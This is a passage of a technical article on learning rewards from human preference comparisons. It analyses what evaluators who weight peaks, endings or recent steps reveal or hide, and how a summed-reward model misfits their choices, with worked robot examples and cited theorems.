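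A strict purpose is to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. A more lenient purpose is to get only the best policies right, which allows more changes to the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the full ranking may be the more prudent standard, because training often fails to find the best policy.

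Skalse and Abate also give a simple test for robustness. A model that meets the third condition is robust to an evaluator who departs from it if and only if the evaluator's choices match what the model predicts for some other, equivalent reward. For example, an evaluator who makes fewer mistakes than the model predicts may choose as if every step reward were twice as large. The algorithm then learns 2r, which ranks all policies correctly.

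In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), evaluators judge each action by its *advantage*, the expected return it gives minus the expected return of the best action in the same state. The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. An algorithm designed for evaluators who sum rewards would learn these advantages and use them as step rewards.

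In the cup example, the best achievable return is 5 from the counter and 4 from the tray, so the advantages are −2 for going straight to the table, 0 for moving to the tray, −1 for waiting there and 0 for going on to the table. These advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with each state's best achievable return as its potential. The tray route still totals 2 more than the direct route. By the test above, the summed-reward model is robust to this mistake if the comparisons include segments of different lengths.

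With equal-length segments and episodes that can end early, the model fails the third condition because of the hidden constant. It would not be safe even if evaluators did sum, so it cannot count as robust to any mistake. In experiments with advantage-based evaluators, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned numbers. One always takes the action with the highest number, which no constant can affect. The other treats the numbers as rewards to add up. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers correctly predicted which method would do better based on whether the robot could gain reward by going in a loop. If it could, adding up the numbers led it to keep going forever, which hurt in tasks it should have finished. Including blank steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

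Assuming the wrong model also can't make up for missing information. Skalse and Abate prove that if an algorithm can learn enough for its purpose while assuming the wrong model of the evaluator, the same data must be sufficient when it knows the correct model. If an evaluator's choices hide something that affects the best policy, assuming that the evaluator sums rewards will not reliably recover it.

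Skalse and Abate also define a graded version of robustness, which requires only that the inferred reward lie within a chosen distance of the true one, not that the two be fully equivalent. This version keeps the second condition, that the assumed model must be able to reproduce the data. Evaluators who judge by peaks generally violate this condition, because no step reward has sums that always match their scores. The fitted reward is then only the one that best approximates their choices.

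## What stays hidden when evaluators weigh peaks, endings or early steps

Suppose the learner knows the evaluation rule exactly and fits that rule instead of a sum. Suppose also that choices follow the logistic formula with a known amount of noise, and that comparisons are unlimited. Anything the learner still can't work out is missing from the data, rather than lost by wrongly assuming a sum.

Few published theorems cover these rules, but short derivations go a long way. If the evaluator prefers σ¹ to σ² with probability p, inverting the logistic formula gives

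U(σ¹) − U(σ²) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Unlimited comparisons therefore reveal only the scores of the compared segments, up to an additive constant shared by all the scores. A change to the step rewards stays hidden exactly when it shifts all these scores by the same amount.

### Five evaluators and one trip across the room

In the cup example with the tray, going straight to the table is worth 3. Reaching the tray is worth 1, each wait there is worth −1, and delivering the cup from the tray is worth 4. The best route goes via the tray without waiting and totals 5.

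Five evaluators compare complete trips from the counter. For now, the peak is the largest step reward, and the recency weights halve with each step back from the end.

| Evaluation rule | What the choices fix | What they leave open | Enough to find the best route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The tray route totals 2 more than the direct one, and each wait costs 1 | How the tray route's total divides between its two steps | Yes |
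| Recency, γ = 0.5 | The tray route scores 1.5 more than the direct one, and 0.75 more than the same route with one wait | How much reaching the tray is worth | No |
| End | The delivery from the tray is worth 1 more than the direct trip | The value of reaching the tray and of waiting | No |
| Peak | The best step via the tray is worth 1 more than the direct trip | Which step that is, and how bad the others are | No |
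| Peak-end | The average of the best and last steps via the tray is 1 more than the direct trip | How that average divides, and how bad the other steps are | No |

If reaching the tray were worth −3 instead of 1, the tray route would total only 1 and the robot should go straight to the table. The end, peak and peak-end evaluators would still make the same choices. They would also do so if waiting were worth +1, in which case an undiscounted robot should wait forever. Knowing the evaluators' rule doesn't help, because these trips contain no evidence about which rewards are right.

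### Weights that depend on position

A position weight of zero hides whatever happens at that position in a segment, though the same step may appear at a different position in another segment. If every segment is a whole episode, the first step is always in the first position, and a zero weight there hides it permanently. Cutting segments at varying points avoids this.

Small weights hide nothing in principle but raise the amount of data needed. Suppose two segments differ only at one position, where the first has a step worth Δ more. With a weight of w, their scores differ by wΔ. If this difference is small, both segments win about half the time, and n comparisons give the log-odds with a standard error of about 2/√n. The standard error of the estimate of Δ is then 2/(w√n), so getting it down to ε takes about

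n = 4 / (w²ε²)

comparisons. With full weight and ε = 0.1, that is 400. Halving the weight quadruples it. Under the recency weights of *B-Pref*, with γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step has a weight of 0.0057, and the number rises to about 12 million. Here too it is much cheaper to show the same step near the end of another clip.

The recency row in the table has a different cause, since all its weights are positive. For an evaluator who sums without discounting, whole episodes hide potential shaping, which adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step and does no harm. Under recency weights γ^(H−t), whole episodes hide a different change:

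r′ = r + Φ(s′) − γΦ(s).

The robot arrives in a state at one step and leaves it at the next, which has a weight 1/γ times as large. The extra factor γ offsets this larger weight, so the two contributions cancel. If the starting and terminal states have a potential of 0, every episode keeps the same recency score, but its plain sum changes by (1 − γ)Φ for each state the robot passes through.

With γ = 0.5 and a potential of −6 for the tray, the reward for reaching the tray falls from 1 to −5, the reward for a wait falls from −1 to −4, and the reward for delivery from the tray rises from 4 to 7. The tray route's recency score stays at 4.5, but its sum falls from 5 to 2, below the direct route's 3. The ambiguity is now harmful because it changes which route has the higher sum.

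Primacy weights, which favor early steps, work like ordinary discounting, so judgments of whole episodes also can't reveal discounted potential shaping. This shaping would be harmless if the goal were the discounted return, but it can reverse the ranking of undiscounted sums.

### Endings and peaks

If an evaluator judges whole episodes only by their endings, the judgments reveal the rewards of only the steps that finish the task. Clips from the middle of episodes reveal the rewards of more steps, but if every clip has five steps, the first four steps of an episode never come last in a clip, so their rewards stay hidden.

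An evaluator who judges by the best moment reveals a step's value only if that step is the peak of some compared segment. Otherwise, the evaluator's choices give at most an upper limit, because a step can't be worth more than the peak of any segment that contains it. The brisk robot's best moment was worth 3, so its spill could be worth −2 or −200 without changing the score. If bad moments can also be peaks, the −200 spill does change the score, but milder steps remain hidden. In a segment whose most extreme moment is worth 3, the other steps can take any value between −3 and 3 without changing the score.

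Judgments that follow the peak-end rule generally reveal more than judgments based on the peak or the ending alone. When two segments have the same peak, their scores differ by half the difference between their last steps. If the best moment counts as the peak, the brisk segment scores 0.5 with a spill worth −2 and −98.5 with one worth −200. A step stays hidden if it is neither the peak nor the last step of any compared segment, such as an awkward but undramatic movement halfway through. Because the ending gets only half weight, measuring it takes about four times as many comparisons as it would at full weight.

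This advantage disappears when the ending is always the peak, as it was with the cup, where delivery was both the best moment and the last one. Many tasks with a clear goal probably work this way if evaluators see only complete, successful episodes.

Shorter clips help with all three rules. The peak of a long clip is also the peak of any shorter clip within it that includes that step, and a step that can end a long clip can also end a short one. So replacing long clips with all the shorter ones inside them never hides a step that was visible before, and often reveals steps that were hidden.

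Comparisons by evaluators who judge by the ending, the best moment or the average of the two don't reveal a constant added to every step reward, even when the segments differ in length. Adding a constant c raises each of these scores by c, however long the segment is. The same is true of the mean. With an evaluator who sums, comparing segments of different lengths does reveal the constant. As with equal-length segments, the wrong constant can change the best policy if episodes can end at different times. Determining the constant would require a comparison with something of known value, such as an empty segment worth 0. The version of the peak that includes bad moments is a partial exception, because it depends on distance from zero and a shift can change which moment is the peak.

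Few real evaluators are likely to follow any of these rules strictly. In the happiness data of Scharbert and colleagues, about 0.68 of the weight was on the mean and 0.11 on the ending. Any weight on the mean gives every step some influence, so no step is hidden merely because of its position or because something better happened nearby. But in a 50-step clip, these weights would give an ordinary step only 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the last step. By the 1/w² rule, learning the ordinary step's value as precisely as the last step's would take about 80 times as many comparisons.

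### Without noise, peaks reveal only a ranking

So far, the learner has used the noise in the choices to measure how far apart two scores are. Suppose the evaluator instead always picks the segment with the better peak. Let f be any strictly increasing function, meaning one that preserves order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between numbers. The largest of several numbers is still the largest after applying f, so

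max(f(r_1), …, f(r_H)) = f(max(r_1, …, r_H)).

An evaluator with step rewards f(r) therefore ranks all segments the same way as one with step rewards r. Their choices can reveal at most the ranking of the step rewards, not their spacing, regardless of segment length. The policy that maximizes the summed reward often depends on that spacing.

For example, suppose a robot has two steps to cross a room. It can glide twice, or it can sprint and then stall.

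| | Sprint | Glide | Stall | Sum: glide, glide | Sum: sprint, stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | glide twice |
| Reward B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | sprint, then stall |

Both rewards rank the steps the same way, with sprinting first and stalling last. A noiseless peak evaluator therefore prefers "sprint, stall" under either reward and answers every other question about these steps the same way. These answers don't mislead a learner who knows the rule, but the learner still can't choose between the policies.

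Knox and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues showed that noiseless evaluators who sum can also leave the spacing undetermined, but whether they do depends on the environment and the available segments. Here, one comparison by an evaluator who sums would distinguish the two rewards, because the evaluator would prefer "glide, glide" under reward A and "sprint, stall" under reward B. A peak evaluator leaves the spacing undetermined in every environment.

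The end rule has the same limitation, because applying f to every step also applies it to the last one. The peak-end rule at least partly avoids it. "Sprint, stall" has a peak-end score of 2.5, while "glide, glide" scores 3 under reward A and 2 under reward B, so even noiseless choices distinguish the two rewards. When bad moments can also be peaks, f must treat gains and losses symmetrically, with f(−x) = −f(x). The choices then also show whether a bad moment is more extreme than a good one, but not by how much.

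If evaluators' choices have logistic noise, and the learner knows how that noise works, it can recover the spacing between rewards for steps that can be peaks. For example, a peak evaluator would choose a one-step clip of sprinting over one of gliding 88% of the time under reward A and 95% under reward B. The learner could also recover the spacing by offering gambles, such as a choice between a certain glide and an even chance of a sprint or a stall. An evaluator who goes by expected scores would take the glide under reward A, where it scores higher than the gamble's expected 2.5, and the gamble under reward B.

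### The reward-process coefficient

A simple division into hidden and visible steps ignores how hard the visible ones are to learn. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, introduce a measure for this, the *reward-process coefficient*. They consider episodes of H steps, each with one overall score. In the notation used here, the coefficient for an evaluation rule U is

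κ = the largest value, over all pairs of candidate rewards r and r′, of

[E(r_1 − r′_1)² + … + E(r_H − r′_H)²] / E[(U_r − U_r′)²],

where U_r is the score of an episode under reward r, and E averages over the episodes in the data.

The numerator measures how much two candidate rewards disagree about individual steps, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about overall scores. A large κ means two quite different rewards can produce almost the same scores. If the denominator is 0 and the numerator isn't, κ is infinite, and no amount of data can distinguish the two rewards.

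The 1/w² rule for position weights holds because, if two rewards differ only at a step with weight w, their scores differ by w times the difference at that step, which makes the ratio 1/w². For the end rule, κ is infinite if two candidates differ only before the last step.

For the sum, Ren and Xie obtain the bound that κ = 1 would give, but they use a separate argument and don't show that κ is 1. A separate argument makes sense because κ can be infinite even for a sum. This happens if one candidate reward adds 1 to every first step of another and subtracts 1 from every second step, since all totals stay the same. The difference doesn't affect which policy is best. κ measures how well individual step rewards can be determined from the data, and a learner may not need to determine them.

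Their all-success rule shows how large κ can be when it is finite. Each step either succeeds (1) or fails (0), and the overall score is the product of the step rewards, so an episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds. In their example, there are two possible actions at each step, only one of which is correct, and the data come from random choices. Take two candidate rewards that disagree about the correct action at every step. They differ by 1 everywhere, so the numerator is H. But their scores differ in only two of the 2^H possible episodes, the two in which the robot follows one of the candidates perfectly. The denominator is therefore 2/2^H, and

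κ ≥ H · 2^(H−1).

That is 5,120 for 10 steps and about 10 million for 20.

This result also applies to peaks. When every step is worth 0 or 1, the product of the step rewards equals the lowest one, so an evaluator who judges episodes by their worst moment has the same coefficient. Swapping successes and failures shows that the coefficient is also the same for an evaluator who judges by the best moment. A peak rule can therefore make learning impractical even when every step is the peak of some episode.

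Ren and Xie give an example where κ is infinite for the maximum. In it, the last step is always worth 1 and all earlier steps are worth less, so every episode scores 1 whatever happened before the end. The peak-end score is also always 1, so it doesn't distinguish the episodes either.

They also prove that κ determines how much data it takes to learn the step rewards. Suppose there are N candidate rewards, scores are at most V in size, and the learner picks the candidate that best fits n scored episodes by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, its squared error, added up over the steps, is at most

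C · κ · V² · log(N/δ) / n,

where C is a fixed number. Doubling κ thus doubles the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee.

The matching lower bound concerns two candidates whose squared distance, the numerator above, is Δ². If the noise in the scores is normally distributed with standard deviation V, and n is at most V²/Δ² times the ratio for this pair, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below Δ²/16. So the data requirement grows in proportion to the ratio here too, whatever algorithm is used.

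These bounds assume that the learner knows the rule and receives a numerical score for each episode. Comparisons generally reveal less, and a comparison between two segments with very different scores reveals almost nothing, so the upper bound doesn't carry over automatically. The impossibility does: if two rewards give every episode the same score, they also give the same choice probabilities. (The policy guarantees in the same paper treat the score itself as the goal.)

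Additive scores can also be hard to learn from, even when the evaluator is unbiased. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that learning a good policy from episode totals is usually almost as efficient as learning from a reward at every step, provided that a fixed set of data could cover the situations that different policies lead to. But they construct two-step tasks where the number of episodes needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the reward, whereas with a reward at each step it grows only with the square of that number.

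### Segments of a single step

All the rules give a one-step segment the same value, except for position weighting, which only changes the scale unless the single weight is zero. Evaluators who disagree about longer segments should therefore agree about one-step segments, and the learner doesn't need to know which rule they use. As with evaluators who sum, single steps don't reveal the constant or the discount factor, and without noise they give only a ranking.

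There is also a statistical case for short segments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, study evaluators who sum each segment and give it a noisy yes or no. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, with step rewards of at most r_max in size. The return lost during learning then has a worst-case bound that contains the factor

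exp(H · r_max / (2m)).

The factor is e raised to half the largest return a segment can have, so it is about 148 for returns of up to 10 and 2.7 for returns of up to 2. A yes-or-no answer gives little information about a segment with a very high return, because the answer is almost always yes. The researchers prove that some exponential dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If evaluators report noisy totals instead, the number of segments hardly matters.

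People find single steps hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, their contractors spent a while working out what was happening. For longer clips, the time needed grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. In Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

Single frames also did much worse in their robotics experiments, where matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Those tests used simulated evaluators, so human confusion can't explain the difference. Longer clips gave the learner more information per comparison, though less per frame. Ties are another problem for short segments. In games where points are rare, two clips often both earn nothing, and the researchers note that using clips instead of single states kept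 such ties from making up most of their data.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) includes a study in which people rated videos of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The study used clips of up to 200 steps because 50-step clips were too short to assess the behaviour properly. Much longer clips tended to make reward learning harder.

Short clips also don't stop evaluators from thinking about what comes next. Assmus and colleagues assume that people add up the rewards in a clip but judge its final step by their estimate of the whole future, which may be off by as much as ν. With clips of L steps and a total of N steps to watch, the error in estimating how good a policy is has the bound

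√(L · log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) · ν,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer of them. The second shrinks, because discounting reduces the effect of the evaluator's guess about the future. At L = 1 the guess is all there is, and its full error remains however many clips the person watches.

In experiments with a simulated running robot and simulated evaluators, Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5 to 40 steps and found that the best length increased with the number of steps the evaluator could watch. Having people judge single steps removes differences in how they combine moments, but makes the learner most dependent on how well people predict the future. A possible compromise is to play a longer clip for context and ask evaluators about one marked step, but the rest of the clip might still influence their answer.

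## What a summed-reward model learns from recency and early-step weighting

In practice, the rule people use to judge clips is rarely known. If a summed-reward model is fitted to judgments from people who give late or early steps extra weight, the fitted reward depends on both those weights and how steps follow one another in the clips they compared.

### Where the fit settles

Training picks the step reward that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If no step reward reproduces the evaluator's choice probabilities, the method still converges, under mild conditions, to the model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one pair of segments, where the evaluator chooses the first with probability p and the model predicts q, it is

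KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is 0 if q = p and positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives this result in a few lines and refers to a 1982 paper by Halbert White for the exact conditions.

When people compare pairs, the average divergence depends on which pairs they see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A model that can't match every pair therefore gives up accuracy on rare pairs to gain it on common ones. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes a related theorem that if no reward reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution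 from which the compared items are drawn.

Chatbot training offers a close parallel. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot itself to fit people's choices, without a separate reward model, so every setting of the chatbot implies a reward for each response. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the implied reward closest to the true one, again weighting pairs by frequency. In the paper's smallest example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the chatbot has only one adjustable number and, near its starting point, can imply only rewards of the form α, −α and 0.

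The first response's true reward is 1 higher than the third's. If nearly all comparisons are between these two, the fitted α is 1, and the model ranks the second response as the worst, although it is really the best. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and second responses, the fitted α is −0.5, and the model ranks the second response as the best. The evaluators follow the same true rewards in both cases, and the data are unlimited.

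The summed-reward model has a similar limitation. A recency evaluator gives every segment a definite score, but the model can only produce scores that are sums of step rewards.

Exact solutions are messy because of the logistic formula, but there is a good approximation for weak preferences, where choices are close to 50–50. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the best fit is then nearly a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the preference strength. In the notation used here, where Δ is the difference between the two segments of a pair and R̂ is the fitted return,

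KL ≈ (ΔU − ΔR̂)² / 8.

If the evaluator's scores differ by 1 and the model predicts no difference, the approximation gives 0.125 and the true divergence is 0.111. If the scores differ by 2, it gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.328, so the approximation is only rough for lopsided choices. It can do better on real data, as in Xing's test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. There it came within about 11% of the actual misfit, although some log-odds were as large as 1.8.

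If the two clips in each pair are independent draws from the same collection, least squares amounts to minimising

Var(U(σ) − R̂(σ)),

the variance across clips of the gap between the evaluator's score and the fitted return. The derivations below use this approximation, except where a perfect fit exists and no approximation is necessary. They also assume logistic choices and clips of equal length.

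If the reward can take a separate value for each kind of step, the best fit correctly predicts how many more times each kind occurs in chosen clips than in rejected ones, however strong the preferences are. The model can therefore credit the wrong step even with unlimited data.

### When the state contains a clock

A clock that counts steps since the clip began turns a position-weighted score into a plain sum, so the summed-reward model can reproduce every choice probability. The divergence falls to 0, and the fitted reward is

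r̂(s,a,t) = w_t r(s,a),

apart from any changes that the comparisons can't reveal even when evaluators do sum.

For example, suppose clips have three steps and the evaluator's weights are 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Plan | True step rewards | True sum | Fitted step rewards | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 |

Someone who summed the rewards would choose plan A 88% of the time, but this evaluator chooses plan B 97% of the time, and the fitted model predicts exactly that. The model would also perfectly predict new comparisons of the same kind, so neither the training loss nor a test on those comparisons would reveal an error. A robot that maximises the fitted reward chooses plan B and loses 2 of the 5 available points.

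Early-step weighting causes the opposite error. With weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, the fitted sums are 10 and 1.5, which happen to be in the right order. But a plan that earns 3 at the first step would score 6 and beat a plan that earns 5 at the last step, which would score 2.5.

The ratio between two steps' weights determines how much reward a robot trained on the fitted reward would give up at one step to gain reward at the other. Under the recency weights of *B-Pref*, with γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the robot would give up 174 points at the first step to gain one point at the last.

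A draining battery, a half-built piece of furniture or the distance already covered can reveal the time almost as well as an explicit clock. But the model has to be able to tell a step's position in the clip, which may differ from its time in the episode. The time in the episode determines the position in the clip if every clip is a whole episode, or if the software always cuts episodes at the same points. If it cuts them at random points, the same step can come first in one clip and last in another. The model then has to give that step a single reward, even though its weight differs between clips.

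### When every order is equally likely

Now suppose the reward can't depend on position at all, and the steps in a clip are independent draws from the same distribution. Knowing which steps a clip contains then says nothing about their order. Each step is equally likely to be in any position, so its expected weight is the average weight, w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_H)/H. Among clips that contain the same steps, the average score is

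E(U | the steps in the clip) = w̄ · (r_1 + … + r_H).

The fitted return also depends only on which steps a clip contains, so the best it can do under least squares is to equal this average. The average is itself a plain sum, so the model can match it exactly with

r̂(s,a) = w̄ · r(s,a),

plus a constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave open.

With weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average weight is 1.17, so every step reward comes out 17% too large, which is a harmless rescaling. The result holds for both recency and primacy, however steep the weights are. The steps don't need to be independent, as long as all orders of the same steps are equally likely.

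The evaluator's reactions to order act as extra noise in the data, because two clips with the same steps in different orders have the same fitted return even if the evaluator clearly prefers one. The learner therefore needs more comparisons. When preferences are strong, the noise also tends to make the fitted rewards somewhat smaller than w̄r, because it pulls the average choice probabilities towards 50%.

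### When one step predicts the next

Behaviour usually has an order. A robot that is carrying a cup will probably deliver it next, and one that has just delivered a cup will probably go back for another. Because of this order, the model can assign some of the credit for a step to neighbouring steps if the evaluator weights positions unequally.

The simplest case has two-step clips, cut at random from a long run of behaviour whose statistics don't change over time (a stationary process). The evaluator gives the first step a weight of 1 − δ and the second a weight of 1 + δ. A positive δ means recency, a negative δ means primacy, and the average weight is 1. Let x stand for a kind of step, meaning a state together with an action, and write the fitted reward as the true one plus a correction:

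r̂(x) = r(x) + δ · c(x).

For a clip that consists of step x followed by step y, the gap between the evaluator's score and the fitted return is

U − R̂ = δ · (r(y) − r(x) − c(x) − c(y)).

Least squares chooses c to minimise the variance of this gap. Adding a constant to c changes nothing, so c can average 0, and the gap then averages 0 too. Setting the derivative with respect to c(x) to zero gives a condition on all the clips that contain x. Leaving out the common factor δ, the average gap in clips where x comes first is

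E(r_next | x) − r(x) − c(x) − E(c_next | x),

and in clips where x comes second it is

r(x) − E(r_prev | x) − c(x) − E(c_prev | x).

Here "next" and "prev" refer to the steps just after and just before x. Because the process is stationary, x comes first as often as it comes second, so the condition is that these two averages add up to zero. The r(x) terms cancel, which leaves

2c(x) + E(c_next | x) + E(c_prev | x) = E(r_next | x) − E(r_prev | x).

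The right-hand side, which is the reward expected just after x minus the reward expected just before it, drives the correction. Under recency, a step tends to gain credit if good steps follow it and lose credit if good steps precede it. Under primacy, the signs are reversed. The neighbours' corrections on the left-hand side carry the effect further along the chain.

As an example, suppose the robot works in rounds of three steps: it loads a cup (worth 0), carries it (0) and delivers it (3). After each step, the robot continues the round in order with probability q. Otherwise it gets muddled, and its next step is one of the three at random. For this process, the equation has the solution

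c(x) = q / (2 − q) × (reward of the step after x in the round − reward of the step before x).

With δ = 0.5, so that the second step counts three times as much as the first, the fitted rewards are as follows.

| Probability q of continuing in order | Loading | Carrying | Delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −1.23 | 1.23 | 3 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first row the steps are independent, and the fitted rewards are correct. As the behaviour becomes more regular, the model fits a higher reward to carrying because a delivery usually follows it, and a lower reward to loading because a delivery usually comes just before it.

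The fit in the last row is exact, even for strong preferences. If the robot never gets muddled, only three clips can occur. "Carry, deliver" has a score of 0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which equals the fitted return of 1.5 + 3. The other two clips also match, with 1.5 for "deliver, load" and 0 for "load, carry". The exact fit needs no clock in the state, because each step always has the same neighbours. A complete round still adds up to 3, an average of 1 a step, but if carrying the cup in circles also earned 1.5 a step, it would earn more than completing rounds.

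Evaluators keep seeing fresh clips as the policy improves. Early in training, a clumsy robot might produce clips like those near the top of the table, and later, a competent one might produce clips like those near the bottom. The fitted value of carrying would then drift from 0 towards 1.5, although neither the task nor the evaluator had changed.

Correlation between neighbouring steps isn't enough to make credit leak in two-step clips. If the robot were as likely to go through the round backwards as forwards, any given step would be as likely to come just after x as just before it, so the right-hand side would be 0 and no credit would leak.

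In longer clips of such reversible behaviour, the model fits the same rewards as it would for an evaluator whose weights were the average of the original weights and those weights in reversed order. For example, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1.25, 1 and 1.25, which leaves a mild bias towards both ends of the clip.

A leak can be visible in the data if the same steps occur in different orders. The summed-reward model predicts a 50% split between "load, deliver" and "deliver, load", but the recency evaluator in the example chooses the clip that ends in a delivery 95% of the time. As the behaviour becomes more regular, the leak grows and the "load, deliver" clips that would reveal it become rarer. They make up about one clip in 18 when q is 0.5 and about one in 90 when q is 0.9, and they never occur when q is 1.

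Where such evidence exists, it appears in the predicted choices and not in the stability of the reward. Pukdee and colleagues constructed a set of choice probabilities that no reward can reproduce, but whose closest reward is the same as that of a reproducible set. After training on 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was close to this shared target in both cases, so checking only whether the reward had converged would not have revealed a problem. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the reproducible set and 6.6 for the other.

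### Geometric weights as a wrong discount factor

The weights that researchers use to simulate biased evaluators are mostly geometric, with each weight a fixed multiple of the one before. Geometric primacy weights, γ^(t−1), are ordinary discounting. Geometric recency weights can be rewritten as

γ^(H−t) = γ^(H−1) · (1/γ)^(t−1),

which is discounting with a factor above 1, so rewards count for more the later they come. In both cases, a learner that fits a plain sum is using the wrong discount factor.

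In *B-Pref*, the learner has no information about the recency bias. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses weights of the same form to simulate noisy evaluators, combined with random choices, mistakes, skipped questions and ties. Lee and colleagues test the weights separately, but on an evaluator whose choices are otherwise noise-free, so formulas that assume logistic noise apply only loosely there.

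With γ = 0.9, neighbouring weights have a ratio of 0.9, which corresponds to δ = 0.053. In two-step clips of the robot's regular round, carrying would then gain only 0.16 instead of 1.5. In longer clips, distant steps have very different weights even when neighbouring weights are similar, so the size of the leak also depends on how far ahead one step predicts another.

Skalse and Abate proved that a learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies when the assumed discount factor is slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper about learning rewards from demonstrations, had presumed that it would. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible distance. They show that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible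 to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

Potential shaping explains why. Demonstrations hide it, so the learner infers the same reward whether the true one is r or r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and must be wrong in at least one case. If the goal uses a different factor γ′, the two rewards are no longer equivalent, because the shaping leaves an extra

(γ − γ′) · Φ(s′)

at every step. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 1 and a potential of 1,000 in some state, every arrival in that state costs 10 points. The potential can be as large as one likes, so a tiny error in the discount factor can have any effect at all.

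This is a worst case, and a learner that favours small rewards would probably avoid such extreme potentials. The argument also applies to a primacy evaluator who compares whole episodes, because discounted potential shaping doesn't change those comparisons either. It doesn't apply to comparisons of clips of every length, because they reveal any potential shaping.

### Discounting that is not exponential

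People's weights need not be geometric. The weights that Lim and colleagues fitted to ratings of pictures are not, and psychologists often find that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people's choices about the future better than exponential (geometric) discounting. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym example. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. For someone with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once they have bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth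 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

Such people handle the conflict in different ways. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys it. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every situation.

Skalse and Abate prove two results about what a demonstrator's behaviour reveals. Both apply to all three types of demonstrator and assume unlimited data, episodes of bounded length and a particular form of noise in the demonstrator's actions.

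- Suppose the demonstrator's discount function differs from the one used in the learner's goal at some delay that an episode could contain. Then there is an environment where, whatever the true reward, some other reward explains the same behaviour but leads to different behaviour under the learner's discounting.
- If the two functions already differ in how much they discount a delay of one step, this happens in almost every environment. The only requirement is that the choice of action affects the probability of reaching some state.

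The gym-goer gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. The gym-goer's demonstrations don't determine the learner's best policy unless the learner's goal also discounts by half at the first step, even if the learner knows exactly how the gym-goer discounts.

These theorems are about demonstrators, who discount from the moment of each decision. An evaluator with hyperbolic primacy weights compares clips and discounts from the start of each one. Cutting clips at different points can still produce the same reversal. Suppose an evaluator with the gym-goer's weights compares three clips with going home at once.

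| Clip | Evaluator's score | True sum | How often the evaluator prefers it to going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | 1 | 13 | 73% |
| Exercise, enjoy (already a member) | −1 | 14 | 27% |
| Buy, go home | −1 | −1 | 27% |

If the value of going home is fixed at 0 and the data contain only the first two comparisons, the summed-reward model fits perfectly, with buying worth 2 and exercising and enjoying worth a combined −1. The best plan under this fitted reward is to buy the membership and go home, as the naïve person does. That plan's true sum is −1, compared with 13 for the full plan.

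If all three comparisons appear equally often, no summed-reward model fits them perfectly. The closest fit gives buying a reward of 0 and the other two steps rewards that sum to 0, so it predicts that each plan in a pair will be preferred 50% of the time.

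## What it learns from peaks, endings and duration neglect

When an evaluator scores a sequence by its peak, no step reward has sums that match the scores for every sequence. The fitted reward is therefore a compromise, even when the steps come in random order and no step can get credit for its neighbours' effect on the score.

### Peaks stretch the top of the scale

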